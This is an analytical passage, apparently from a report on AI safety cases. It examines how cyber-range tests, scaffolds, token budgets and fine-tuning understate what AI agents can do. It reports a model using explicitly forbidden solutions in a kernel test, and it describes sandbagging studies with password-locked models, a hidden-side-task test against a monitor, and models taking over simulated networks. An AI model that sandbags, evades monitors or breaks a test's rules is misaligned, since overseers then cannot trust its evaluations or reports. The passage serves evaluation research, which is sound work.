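An exploit is one part of an attack. To test whole attacks, the AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must move from one machine to the next. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates a human would need 20 hours to complete. Another, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. In both, the agent starts with access to the network, and no defenders respond to its actions.

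The AI Security Institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its designers followed many standard defensive practices and, unlike in the earlier ranges, did not plant a weak route for the agent to find. The results below come from three of the institute's posts: *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April), *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May), and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026).

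| Range | Model | Complete takeovers | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | none | April |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | April |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | May |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | none | April |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | May |
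| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | December |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run | December |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | every completed run | December |

Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range in April, but a newer version of the same model completed it about a month later. A safety case therefore has to identify the exact version that was tested. The April failure was also poor evidence about whether the model could attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computing sections of the range.

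On the Zero Energy range, the change came between an OpenAI model released in July and its successors that autumn. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per takeover (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The institute had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said they had expected it to withstand attacks for much longer.

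This result has important limits, because the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no login credentials. They effectively began like an intruder who already had a foothold. The result is evidence of how quickly a failed test can go out of date, but not that hacking ability arises without training, because OpenAI may have trained the Astra models for security work.

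The institute has tried to measure the pace by estimating how long a human expert would need for each of a set of short hacking tasks, then finding the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Over a year, the length would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the November rate and 5.9 at the February rate. A developer who used the November estimate to plan for moving the office agent to a newer model a year later would therefore have allowed for less than half the growth that the February estimate implied.

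This trend compares successive models, so an agent already in use does not necessarily improve at the same rate. A company that keeps its office agent on an old model could rely on an old test for longer, provided the test was sound. Thesis9 notes that even GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.

### Doubts about the Mythos Preview case

Some observers doubt that the ability appeared without training. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a post on the AI researcher Beren Millidge's website, suggests that most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning directly on inventing cyberattacks and defending against them. This is only a suspicion, and Anthropic's statement contradicts it. But the word "explicitly" in that statement leaves open the possibility that the model learned the ability indirectly. A developer that rewards a model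 for repairing security bugs is teaching it where such bugs occur and how to check that they are real, even if no training task involves writing an exploit.

Nobody outside Anthropic can settle this without a record of the training tasks. If Millidge is right, Mythos Preview is an ordinary example of a model learning what its developer trained it to do, and Representativeness still holds. The example would then mainly show that outsiders have trouble checking Distance. A developer arguing from weak transfer would need to let reviewers examine the training record, since a one-sentence description of it can be accurate and still omit important details.

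Others doubt that there was much of a jump. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and treated finding flaws separately from exploiting them. For exploits, it combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some claims that the two models were equally good relied on an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks where both scored close to the maximum.

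The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in model credits to the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms.

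The security start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. People sometimes cite this as evidence that Mythos Preview was nothing special, but *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AISLE tested whether models could reason about exploits and did not ask them to build any.

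Epoch AI's distinction narrows the case but doesn't refute it. A model that was already good at finding flaws became much better at exploiting them, and an attacker needs to do both. The review also makes the change less surprising. The model was only 7 months ahead of a rising trend, so anyone who had followed that trend in 2025 would have expected an ability of this kind within the year.

### Where one domain ends and another begins

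Even if Anthropic's account is accurate, hacking is fairly close to programming. Carlini and colleagues observe that the improvements that help Mythos Preview repair flaws also help it exploit them. The AI Security Institute describes software engineering as a broader skill set related to hacking, and notes that the length of software tasks models can complete has been doubling every 4.2 months, close to its own February figure for hacking. Mythos Preview is therefore poor evidence that a model trained only to book dental appointments would learn to break into networks.

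But someone who raises this objection to protect Weak transfer has to give up Distance for any agent that has trained on much programming. Coding and intrusion share most of what defines a domain, because they involve the same background knowledge, inputs (source code and error messages) and actions (running commands and writing programs). A maintainer and an attacker can look for the same mistake in the same file. They want to do different things with it, but the definition of a domain doesn't include the aim of a task.

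It is harder to say how similar the office agent's work is to intrusion, because a developer might describe very different tasks as office work. Entering expenses in a form has little in common with intrusion, writing spreadsheet formulas has somewhat more, and writing a script that logs in to a supplier's database and copies out the invoices has a lot.

Specialists also divide hacking into domains in different ways. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, sorts its short challenges into attacks on networks, research into flaws and how to exploit them, and evading detection. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, instead divides targets by how closely they resemble the model's training data. It predicts that Mythos Preview will be strongest on familiar software such as browsers and Linux, and weakest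 on industrial control systems and medical device software. By that standard, a hospital's website and its infusion pumps are in different domains, although one intruder might attack both.

How a developer draws the boundaries between domains determines which premise is hard to defend. If the domains are broad, so that everything involving code is a single domain, Distance fails for nearly every useful agent. If they are narrow, Distance is easy to satisfy, but the developer then has to argue that each of hundreds of dangerous domains behaves like the few that researchers have tested.

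The boundaries between domains have to be set before anyone sees the results. If two tasks counted as one domain whenever training on one greatly improved the other, weak transfer between domains would be true by definition, and no experiment could count against it. For example, Xi and colleagues found that training on trivia questions improved shopping by 18.5 points. Under that definition, someone defending the claim of weak transfer could answer that shopping and trivia are one domain.

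The developer usually decides, because it writes the safety case, but it also has an interest in the answer. Statistics could make the decision depend less on the developer's judgment. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined whether benchmarks that imitate paid professional work measure anything distinct from general ability. It used 96 configurations of frontier models, all scored on the same twelve benchmarks. Four of the twelve imitated professional or agentic work, including command-line jobs and customer service.

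Zhu applied two tests. One looked for a common factor, a hidden quantity that would make the four work benchmarks rise and fall together for reasons that overall ability did not explain. After adjusting for the models' release dates, Zhu found no such factor. The other test hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the rest. Here a profile with three factors did better than a single average, explaining 81% of the variation in the work benchmarks compared with 77%. (This held for the linear prediction methods, which worked best, and reversed for methods based on decision trees.)

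Two reasonable tests of whether professional work is a separate domain gave different results, and the predictive advantage extended to most of the other benchmarks, so it was not specific to work. A developer could run the same tests on intrusion scores, but the tests compare existing models and do not measure how training on spreadsheets would change any one of them. At most, a reviewer could learn from them that the scores give little support for a boundary in the safety case.

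### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether developers can predict the dangerous abilities that models gain without training for them. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' results would not predict it. Their examples included arithmetic and unscrambling words, on which models scored near chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply.

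Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharp turn often comes from the scoring. Suppose that a task has n steps, that the model gets each step right with probability p, and that only a perfect attempt counts. If the steps are independent:

chance of completing the task = p^n

A model that is 90% reliable at each step completes a 32-step task, the length of The Last Ones, about 3% of the time. At 97% reliability, it succeeds about 38% of the time. On a graph of completed tasks, this small improvement at each step can look like a new ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers by how many symbols were wrong, improvement looked much more gradual.

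In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text. They found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until text prediction reached a certain level, even when scores gave credit for nearly correct answers. Some abilities may therefore have real thresholds, although many of the early examples depended heavily on the metric used.

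Several results for Mythos Preview fit the smoother account, because partial results from Opus 4.6 had given some warning. Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones, but it averaged 16 of the 32 steps. The first version of Mythos Preview achieved a complete takeover in three of ten attempts, although its average rose only to 22 steps. In Anthropic's tests on open-source projects, Opus 4.6 was already causing many minor crashes, although it never took complete control of a program.

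The ExploitBench results are less reassuring. The benchmark has five scoring tiers and gives partial credit for 16 separate abilities, so gradual progress should not look like a sudden jump. Yet only Mythos Preview reliably escaped the engine's sandbox, doing so in more than half of the 41 cases. There may be obstacles that a model either can or cannot overcome, however finely the test is graded.

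Partial scores change smoothly and give useful warning, but they don't always measure what matters to the victim. An intruder who completes 31 steps may still be locked out of the machine that holds the hospital's records, so harm can instead follow the rate of complete attacks, which changes more abruptly.

### Scores that rise together

Comparisons of many AI models show that those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If training an agent at shopping barely improves it at household chores, one might instead expect each model to be good mainly at whatever its developer emphasised. In Zhu's data, every pair of the twelve benchmarks was positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean that all the benchmarks ranked the models identically and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5%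 of the variation that the benchmarks shared.

Other studies, with older or smaller models, found the same general pattern. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes two earlier ones, with average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73. Correlations can be even higher among school and university subjects. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), many subjects in law, medicine, history and psychology rank models almost exactly as an overall score does, with correlations above 0.98.

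College mathematics was an exception in the same study, with a correlation of only 0.442 to the overall ranking. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a correlation of just 0.04 between a coding test and a difficult test of general knowledge, though some of its correlations may rest on as few as five models.

These correlations do not contradict the experiments on transfer, which measure how one round of training changes one model. The correlations compare different models, which usually differ in size, data, training methods and age all at once. Similarly, among children aged six to sixteen, those who are better at arithmetic can also jump further because the older ones are better at both, but extra arithmetic lessons will not improve a child's long jump.

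A simple formula separates the two effects:

score in a domain = effect of general ability + skill specific to the domain

A new generation of models can raise the first term in nearly every domain, whereas a few weeks of practice at household chores mainly raise the second term, and only for chores. Release date plays a role similar to that of the children's age. In Zhu's data, it accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. Adjusting every benchmark for release date reduced that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the size of the reduction was very uncertain because there were only 96 configurations.

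The general term could reflect a broad competence in newer models that helps in every subject, as Anthropic suggests for Mythos Preview. It could also reflect developers training each generation on more material in every subject, which would raise all the scores together. Zhu's data cannot distinguish these explanations, because release date is a proxy for everything that changes in newer models. An experiment could distinguish them by comparing two frontier models that are identical except that one is trained without security material. If competence is broad, that model should still become good at breaking into computer systems.

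The difference matters to a developer who wants to build a safer model by leaving things out of its training, but less to one who builds an office agent on somebody else's model, which has the ability either way. Suppose that three successive generations of the underlying model score 5, 25 and 48 on the invented intrusion test, where 50 is the dangerous level, and that office training adds 3 points each time. Transfer is equally weak in all three generations, but the office agents score 8, 28 and 51, so the third passes the dangerous level.

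## How test conditions understate what an agent can do

The intrusion scores of 5, 25 and 48 in that example are a safe basis for a decision only if each was the best the model could do. This premise is called full measurement. The elicitation gap is how much better the model could have done with the same weights (parameters). It includes any improvement that needs no further training, such as from a better prompt, a better scaffold, more attempts, more computing power or memory that the agent builds up as it works. Sandbagging also widens the gap. Testers can't observe a model's best performance directly, so they change one of these conditions and see how far the score moves.

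### Prompts, scaffolds and tools

Simply prompting a model to keep working can raise its score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of six frontier models on 100 software problems from SWE-Bench Pro. After each answer, the testers told each model only that they had saved its answer and that it could refine it or try something different. The share of problems solved rose by 12.7 percentage points between the first answer and the best level reached. Models tended to keep a correct answer once they found it on this benchmark, so lucky guesses don't explain the gain.

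Some hacking tests use similar prompts. In one version of ExploitBench, the scaffold prompts a model to continue if it stops early and tells it when its turns are running out. Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview fully exploited 21 of the 41 flaws, counting successes both with and without these prompts.

The choice of scaffold can matter more. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tests whether agents can find a flaw in real software, prove it by crashing the program, and repair it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused a crash in 9.3% of 615 tasks with OpenHands, a general-purpose coding scaffold, and in 18.1% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. Both scaffolds had the same time limit and a budget of $10 per run.

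Two scaffolds can also get similar scores while solving different tasks. In *CyberGym* (2025), four scaffolds running GPT-4.1 had similar success rates. Together, they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly double the best individual rate. Some of that increase comes from having four attempts instead of one, but a tester using only one scaffold would have missed almost half of the tasks the model solved.

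### The kernel-optimisation result

The clearest example in a developer's own safety testing comes from Claude Opus 4.6. To help judge whether the model could automate AI research, Anthropic asked it to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs a core calculation for an AI system. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about an hour to achieve a 4-fold speedup, 8 hours for 200-fold and 40 hours for 300-fold.

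With the standard scaffold, the model's best speedup was 190-fold, equivalent to just under a day of expert work. An experimental scaffold more than doubled that to 427-fold, well above the 300-fold threshold for 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic concluded that the model had "some capability overhang constrained by current tooling".

Both figures are best results rather than averages, and they come from one task. The model's average score had already exceeded the formal pass mark of 100-fold, so the new scaffold did not turn a fail into a pass. Anthropic also found that the model had used explicitly forbidden solutions in two subtasks of a kernel test, but thought such flaws did not affect its overall assessment. Even so, anyone relying on the standard scaffold would have placed the model below the 300-fold threshold, when it could already go well past it.

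Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges weak elicitation in two other tests of the same model. One, Subversion Strategy, examines whether a model could misbehave so rarely that the misbehavior would not show up in testing but would in a large deployment. Anthropic called the model "clearly under-elicited" on this test and had no confidence in the value of the results.

The other, SHADE-Arena, tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task while appearing to work only on its main one. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic tried several prompts but did not fine-tune the model for the task, and acknowledged that the model might have succeeded under other circumstances. The 18% is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

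### More attempts and larger budgets

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The AI Security Institute recorded three complete takeovers by Mythos Preview in ten attempts at The Last Ones. If the true success rate was 30%, a tester who ran the model once would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail, and one who ran it three times would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing only failures. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, but that result is statistically compatible with a success rate as high as 26%.

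Extra attempts help more when the model gets feedback on whether each one worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert academic questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated attempts raised scores by 9.3 points without this feedback and 25.2 points with it. An intruder usually gets this feedback from the target, because a successful exploit gives access to the machine.

Attackers may have only one chance to use an exploit, as Cheng and colleagues point out, so an unreliable one may be worth little to them. This is a reason not to count the best of many attempts, but it is weaker when an attacker can install the same software and practise on a private copy first.

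A strict scoring rule can also hide successes. ExploitGym counts an exploit only if it uses the flaw that the testers had in mind, although a break-in through another flaw would matter just as much to the computer's owner. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times under that rule, but it broke in and retrieved the secret 226 times when exploits of other flaws are included. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 15 and 36.

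Of these conditions, the computing budget is the best measured in hacking. Testers usually limit it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, testers raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. With the higher limit, the best models completed hacking tasks that take an expert about 14 hours 80% of the time, up from tasks of about 2 hours. On two software benchmarks, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%.

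Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens, so a tester who allowed 10 million would have recorded every model as failing, however capable.

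The February estimate that this task length doubles every 4.7 months also came from tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper when the limit was 50 million tokens. A developer who relied on tests with the smaller limit would underestimate both what current models can do and how fast newer models are improving.

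Many attackers can afford large token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Testers pay far more than an attacker would because they have to run many tasks several times each, while an attacker needs only one success.

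### Memory and context

A model can also do badly because the test setup discards its earlier work. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The benchmark's official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a rerun in which the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

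OpenAI had a commercial interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a similar effect with another model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the model kept its reasoning and summarised long conversations. At a low reasoning effort setting, the score rose from 17.5% to 98.0%.

ARC Prize now reports scores with both a uniform scaffold and general-purpose settings. Its co-founder François Chollet told The Decoder (*OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*) that general-purpose settings available to all customers are fair if testers report them. A uniform scaffold is useful for comparing models from different companies, but a safety case needs the score with general-purpose settings because OpenAI's own products already use them.

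An agent can also build up useful context during ordinary work, as the grid-game model in Chen, Shi and colleagues' study did with its notes. An office agent that keeps permanent notes might be more capable after three months at one company than on the day of its test.

### Unfamiliar interfaces in transfer studies

The elicitation gap is a particular problem for the argument from weak transfer, because training can change the size of the gap as well as the model's skill. An agent that has practised with one set of commands may do badly with another set even when the task is the same. A transfer study would record this as a failure to transfer:

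measured transfer = change in skill − loss from the unfamiliar interface

In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents depend on the names of their actions. They renamed the actions in 16 environments, using related words in one set and meaningless symbols in the other, but kept the tasks and the descriptions of what each action did. AgentLM-14b, which was trained on recordings of another model's successful attempts, scored 61.2 in the online shop WebShop with the original names, but only 4.4 and 3.1 with the two new sets. The older GPT-3.5, which did not have this training, scored 46 with the original names and more than 50 with either new set.

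They also compared models before and after training. These are the scores for household chores in ALFWorld:

| Model | Original names | First new set | Second new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 46 | 47 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 51 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Gemma3-12B before training | 22.5 | 25 | 27 |
| Gemma3-12B after training | 46 | 31.5 | 13 |

Training Qwen3-8B on household chores raised its score by 5 points with the original names but lowered it by 10.5 and 14.5 points with the new ones. Anyone who treated the renamed version as a separate domain would have found negative transfer, even though the chores were the same.

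Renaming can also hurt a model without this training. GPT-5-mini's WebShop score fell from 36.2 to 1.25 with one of the new sets of names, so some of the collapse in trained models may come from names that are hard to use. In most environments, though, the untrained models handled the new names well.

Gu and colleagues trained their models to imitate recordings, but the problem also occurs with reinforcement learning, which most transfer studies use. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) found in *One Task, Many Interfaces* that unfamiliar changes to the interface cut a trained tool-using agent's accuracy by nearly 25%. Training the agent further to choose equivalent tools under different names recovered 10.5% without reducing its accuracy on the original interface.

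Some of the weak transfer in the five-environment experiment may therefore be due to the test conditions. Xi and colleagues suspected that the 7B model did badly in WebShop because it had come to depend on BabyAI's lists of available actions. If so, the model may have kept most of its ability to shop.

Suppose that training the office agent on spreadsheets improves its planning enough to add 12 points on the intrusion test, but its reliance on spreadsheet commands lowers its score by 9. The measured transfer would be 3 points. Someone could then write an adapter, a short program that presents network tools under the names the agent knows and translates its commands back, and recover much of the missing 9 points without changing the model. Tajdini and colleagues use such an adapter to give their own agent the neutral tool names it trained with.

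In this case, transfer seems weak only because the tests do not measure everything the agent can do. The same flaw makes the finished agent look incapable, so the two results do not confirm each other.

A safety case can correctly claim that a particular agent is harmless in a setting where it can't use the unfamiliar interface, provided that nobody can change the agent's scaffold. This doesn't support the same claim about the underlying model or later versions of the product.

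### Separating the interface from the skill

A tester can vary the interface by running the same intrusion tasks with their usual commands, with commands named like those in the office training, and with neutral labels. The tester should run each version before and after the training. If the scores differ widely between versions, the interface accounts for part of the result, and the highest score is the best estimate of the skill. It helps to change one condition at a time. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), British, European and Australian government testers did this with two open models on 40 hacking challenges and 79 coding tasks, measuring the effect of individual settings such as the token limit.

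The tester can also put a few worked examples in the prompt that show how to use the interface for something harmless, such as listing the files in a folder. If the intrusion score then jumps, the agent probably had the skill and lacked only the right commands. If the examples showed actual break-ins, a higher score would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have learned to hack from them.

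An agent's average score can hide ability that shows up in its best of several attempts. Suppose two agents each average 10% on a set of intrusion tasks. One always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, so its best-of-eight score is still 10%. The other has a 10% chance on every task, so it solves about 57% of them at least once in eight attempts. The second agent has the skill but uses it unreliably, which a better scaffold might fix. Xi and colleagues averaged their scores over eight attempts, so those scores cannot distinguish these two cases.

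### Improvements after release

The gap that matters to a safety case includes gains from techniques invented after the test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues made this point in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Most of the techniques they surveyed raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. These techniques included tools, prompting methods, scaffolds and fine-tuning that takes little compute.

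Newer results, obtained without fine-tuning, also support the view that test conditions understate what an agent can do. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings, and Anthropic's experimental scaffold more than doubled the kernel speedup. As prices fall, more people can also afford larger token budgets. Anthropic allowed for some of this when it asked its staff what Opus 4.6 might do after three months of better scaffolding and tools.

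AI models can now write scaffolds for each other, so improvements may take less human work than before. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), MiniMax M3 averaged 0.107 with Claude Code and 0.341 with a scaffold written by Claude Opus 5.5. The average covers only five tasks, so one extra success could account for most of the increase. The same scaffold scored lower than Claude Code with two other models.

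*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) found similarly mixed results when models revised their own scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3. Of 18 final scaffolds that were cheaper to run, only five gained more than five points on games not used in development. Improvements on familiar tasks often failed to carry over to new ones, as is also true of gains from training.

This unreliability is less reassuring than it seems, because a customer or an attacker can try twenty scaffolds and keep the one that works. A developer should therefore base its estimate of later gains on the best scaffold likely to become available, and update the estimate when a better one appears.

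### When a failed test can support the claim

Testing can still show inability, because extra effort often stops helping. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the token limit on SWE-Bench Pro from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. On a set of medical conversations, scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens. In The Last Ones, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress well short of a takeover, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability.

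MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also reports that performance eventually levels off as inference compute increases, and that models with more training score higher at any given level of inference compute. A model trained with one-tenth as much compute as another needs about 25 times as much inference compute to match it.

A failed test is good evidence if it has the following features:

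- The score has stopped rising as the token limit increases. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak when it is below one point per tenfold increase in tokens. The tester also has to check that the runs did not simply hit a time limit or a cap on steps, which can flatten the curve artificially.
- The agent has the tools, memory and settings that customers get, and specialists have also tried to build a scaffold that makes it succeed at the dangerous task.
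- There are enough attempts to make a modest success rate visible. It takes about 60 failures in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 5%.
- The results include partial progress and the best attempt on each task as well as the average.
- The remaining distance to the dangerous level is larger than the gains that other testers have found by improving the same conditions.

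The examples above show roughly a doubling from a better scaffold, a tripling from better memory and a sevenfold increase in task length from a larger budget. These gains overlap, because better memory helps an agent use a larger budget, so multiplying them together would be wrong. A tester who has already used good memory and a large budget needs a margin only for the remaining gains.

On the invented intrusion test, where a score of 50 is dangerous, an office agent that scores 5 after thorough elicitation would stay below that threshold even if someone later tripled its score, but an agent that scores 20 would reach 60.

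A score of zero needs more care, because multiplying it to allow for understatement still gives zero. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of one game without a special scaffold and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the scaffold. The scores without the scaffold gave no indication of which game it would help with.

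## What fine-tuning reveals or adds

The elicitation gap covers what a tester could gain without further training. Stability, the sixth premise of the argument from weak transfer, also requires that nobody can easily train the dangerous ability into the model later or train away whatever was suppressing it. A developer can test this directly by fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task and measuring how much its score rises.

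Suppose three office agents each score 5 on an intrusion test where 50 is dangerous, and a tester trains all three on examples of break-ins. The first reaches 60 after a single example, so it could probably break into networks all along and something was suppressing the ability. The second reaches 60 after a week of training on several thousand examples, because it already had most of the necessary skills. The third gets the same week of training and reaches only 9, because it lacks the background knowledge needed to learn from the examples. Although the original scores were identical, the claim that the agent could not break into networks was false of the first, true of the second only until someone trained it for a week, and fairly secure for the third.

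### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), a model exhibits an ability if it does the task well when asked, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. It is reasonable to ask a model to translate from French like a professional, but not to paste a French dictionary into the prompt, because the dictionary supplies the ability. This definition leaves out anything the model could do only after fine-tuning, so the second office agent might not possess the ability to break into networks, even though it could do so after a week of fine-tuning.

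Evaluators normally can't check whether they have found everything a model possesses, because nobody knows the right answer. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by hiding abilities themselves. They trained a capable model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password, in which case it answered at full strength. The password reveals the model's true level. The experimenter then tries to reach that level without it, and can measure success as:

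share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

On tasks with long written answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others, and training on one subject could unlock another even when the two had different passwords.

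Demonstrations from a weaker model worked less well. The locked model did better than its teacher but often remained far below its own full strength. This is a problem for testing models that are better than any available teacher. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their result weakens the conclusions anyone can draw from tests like Anthropic's, which checked Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

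A tester without demonstrations can use reinforcement learning if a program can mark the answers. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming, but it did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were few correct answers to reward.

### A game of hide and seek

A model can sandbag without scheming. Its developer might train it to fail a regulator's test, or might try to remove a dangerous ability but only hide it. The tester sees the same low score in each case.

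*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could catch sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Cedar imitated a smaller model on a wide range of tasks, while Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises where the player has to find a hidden piece of text. Oak did badly on these when its tool descriptions had the usual four-space indentation, but better with two spaces, which served as its "password". A blue team that knew none of this had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

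In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect the models' internal activity. It judged one of the five models correctly and recommended deploying only Cedar. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train the models. It now detected the problem with Cedar, but still judged only two of the five models correctly.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. One correct demonstration of the test task was enough to raise Cedar's score above its password-unlocked level on every test where it sandbagged. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 points.

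The password had raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the training did more than remove the sandbagging. Some of the other 22 points may have come from better use of the tools, or from undoing damage caused by the red team's own training. Honest models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and several reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe because their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by copying the demonstration. An evaluator therefore can't conclude from a higher score after training that a model was hiding something. This matters less for an inability claim, since an agent that can break into a network after one example is dangerous whatever caused the improvement. But a trained model may also have memorised the test, as the tic-tac-toe scores suggest.

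Oak also shows a weakness in the argument from weak transfer. Fine-tuning it on a demonstration from a set of reasoning problems raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its hacking score. Oak had hidden hacking ability that this training did not reach, yet in a transfer study the result would look like evidence that reasoning and hacking are unrelated. Similarly, if office training does not improve an office agent's intrusion score, the agent may be sandbagging on intrusion. The developer can rule this out only by training it on intrusion itself.

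Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help either, and made most of their scores worse. Earlier studies found that this sometimes helped, but they often used training examples much more similar to the test.

Taylor and colleagues are cautious about their success with single demonstrations. Both sandbagging models came from the same Llama model, and the red team had trained them to sandbag automatically. To avoid being changed, a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might do well on tasks that looked like training and continue to underperform elsewhere. Under reinforcement learning, it could avoid ever producing a good attempt for the tester to reward. For some tasks, such as open-ended research, there may also be no correct demonstration to train on.

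### Disagreement about how reliable fine-tuning is

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made password-locked models harder to unlock by adding circuit-breaking, further training that scrambles a model's internal activity whenever the password is missing. They also compared ways of unlocking models and recommended fine-tuning. Two papers from 2026 have since reached different conclusions about it.

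In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) built eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice science questions, fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the hidden performance. The paper's own method, which edits the model's activity as it runs without changing the weights, recovered 94% to 101%.

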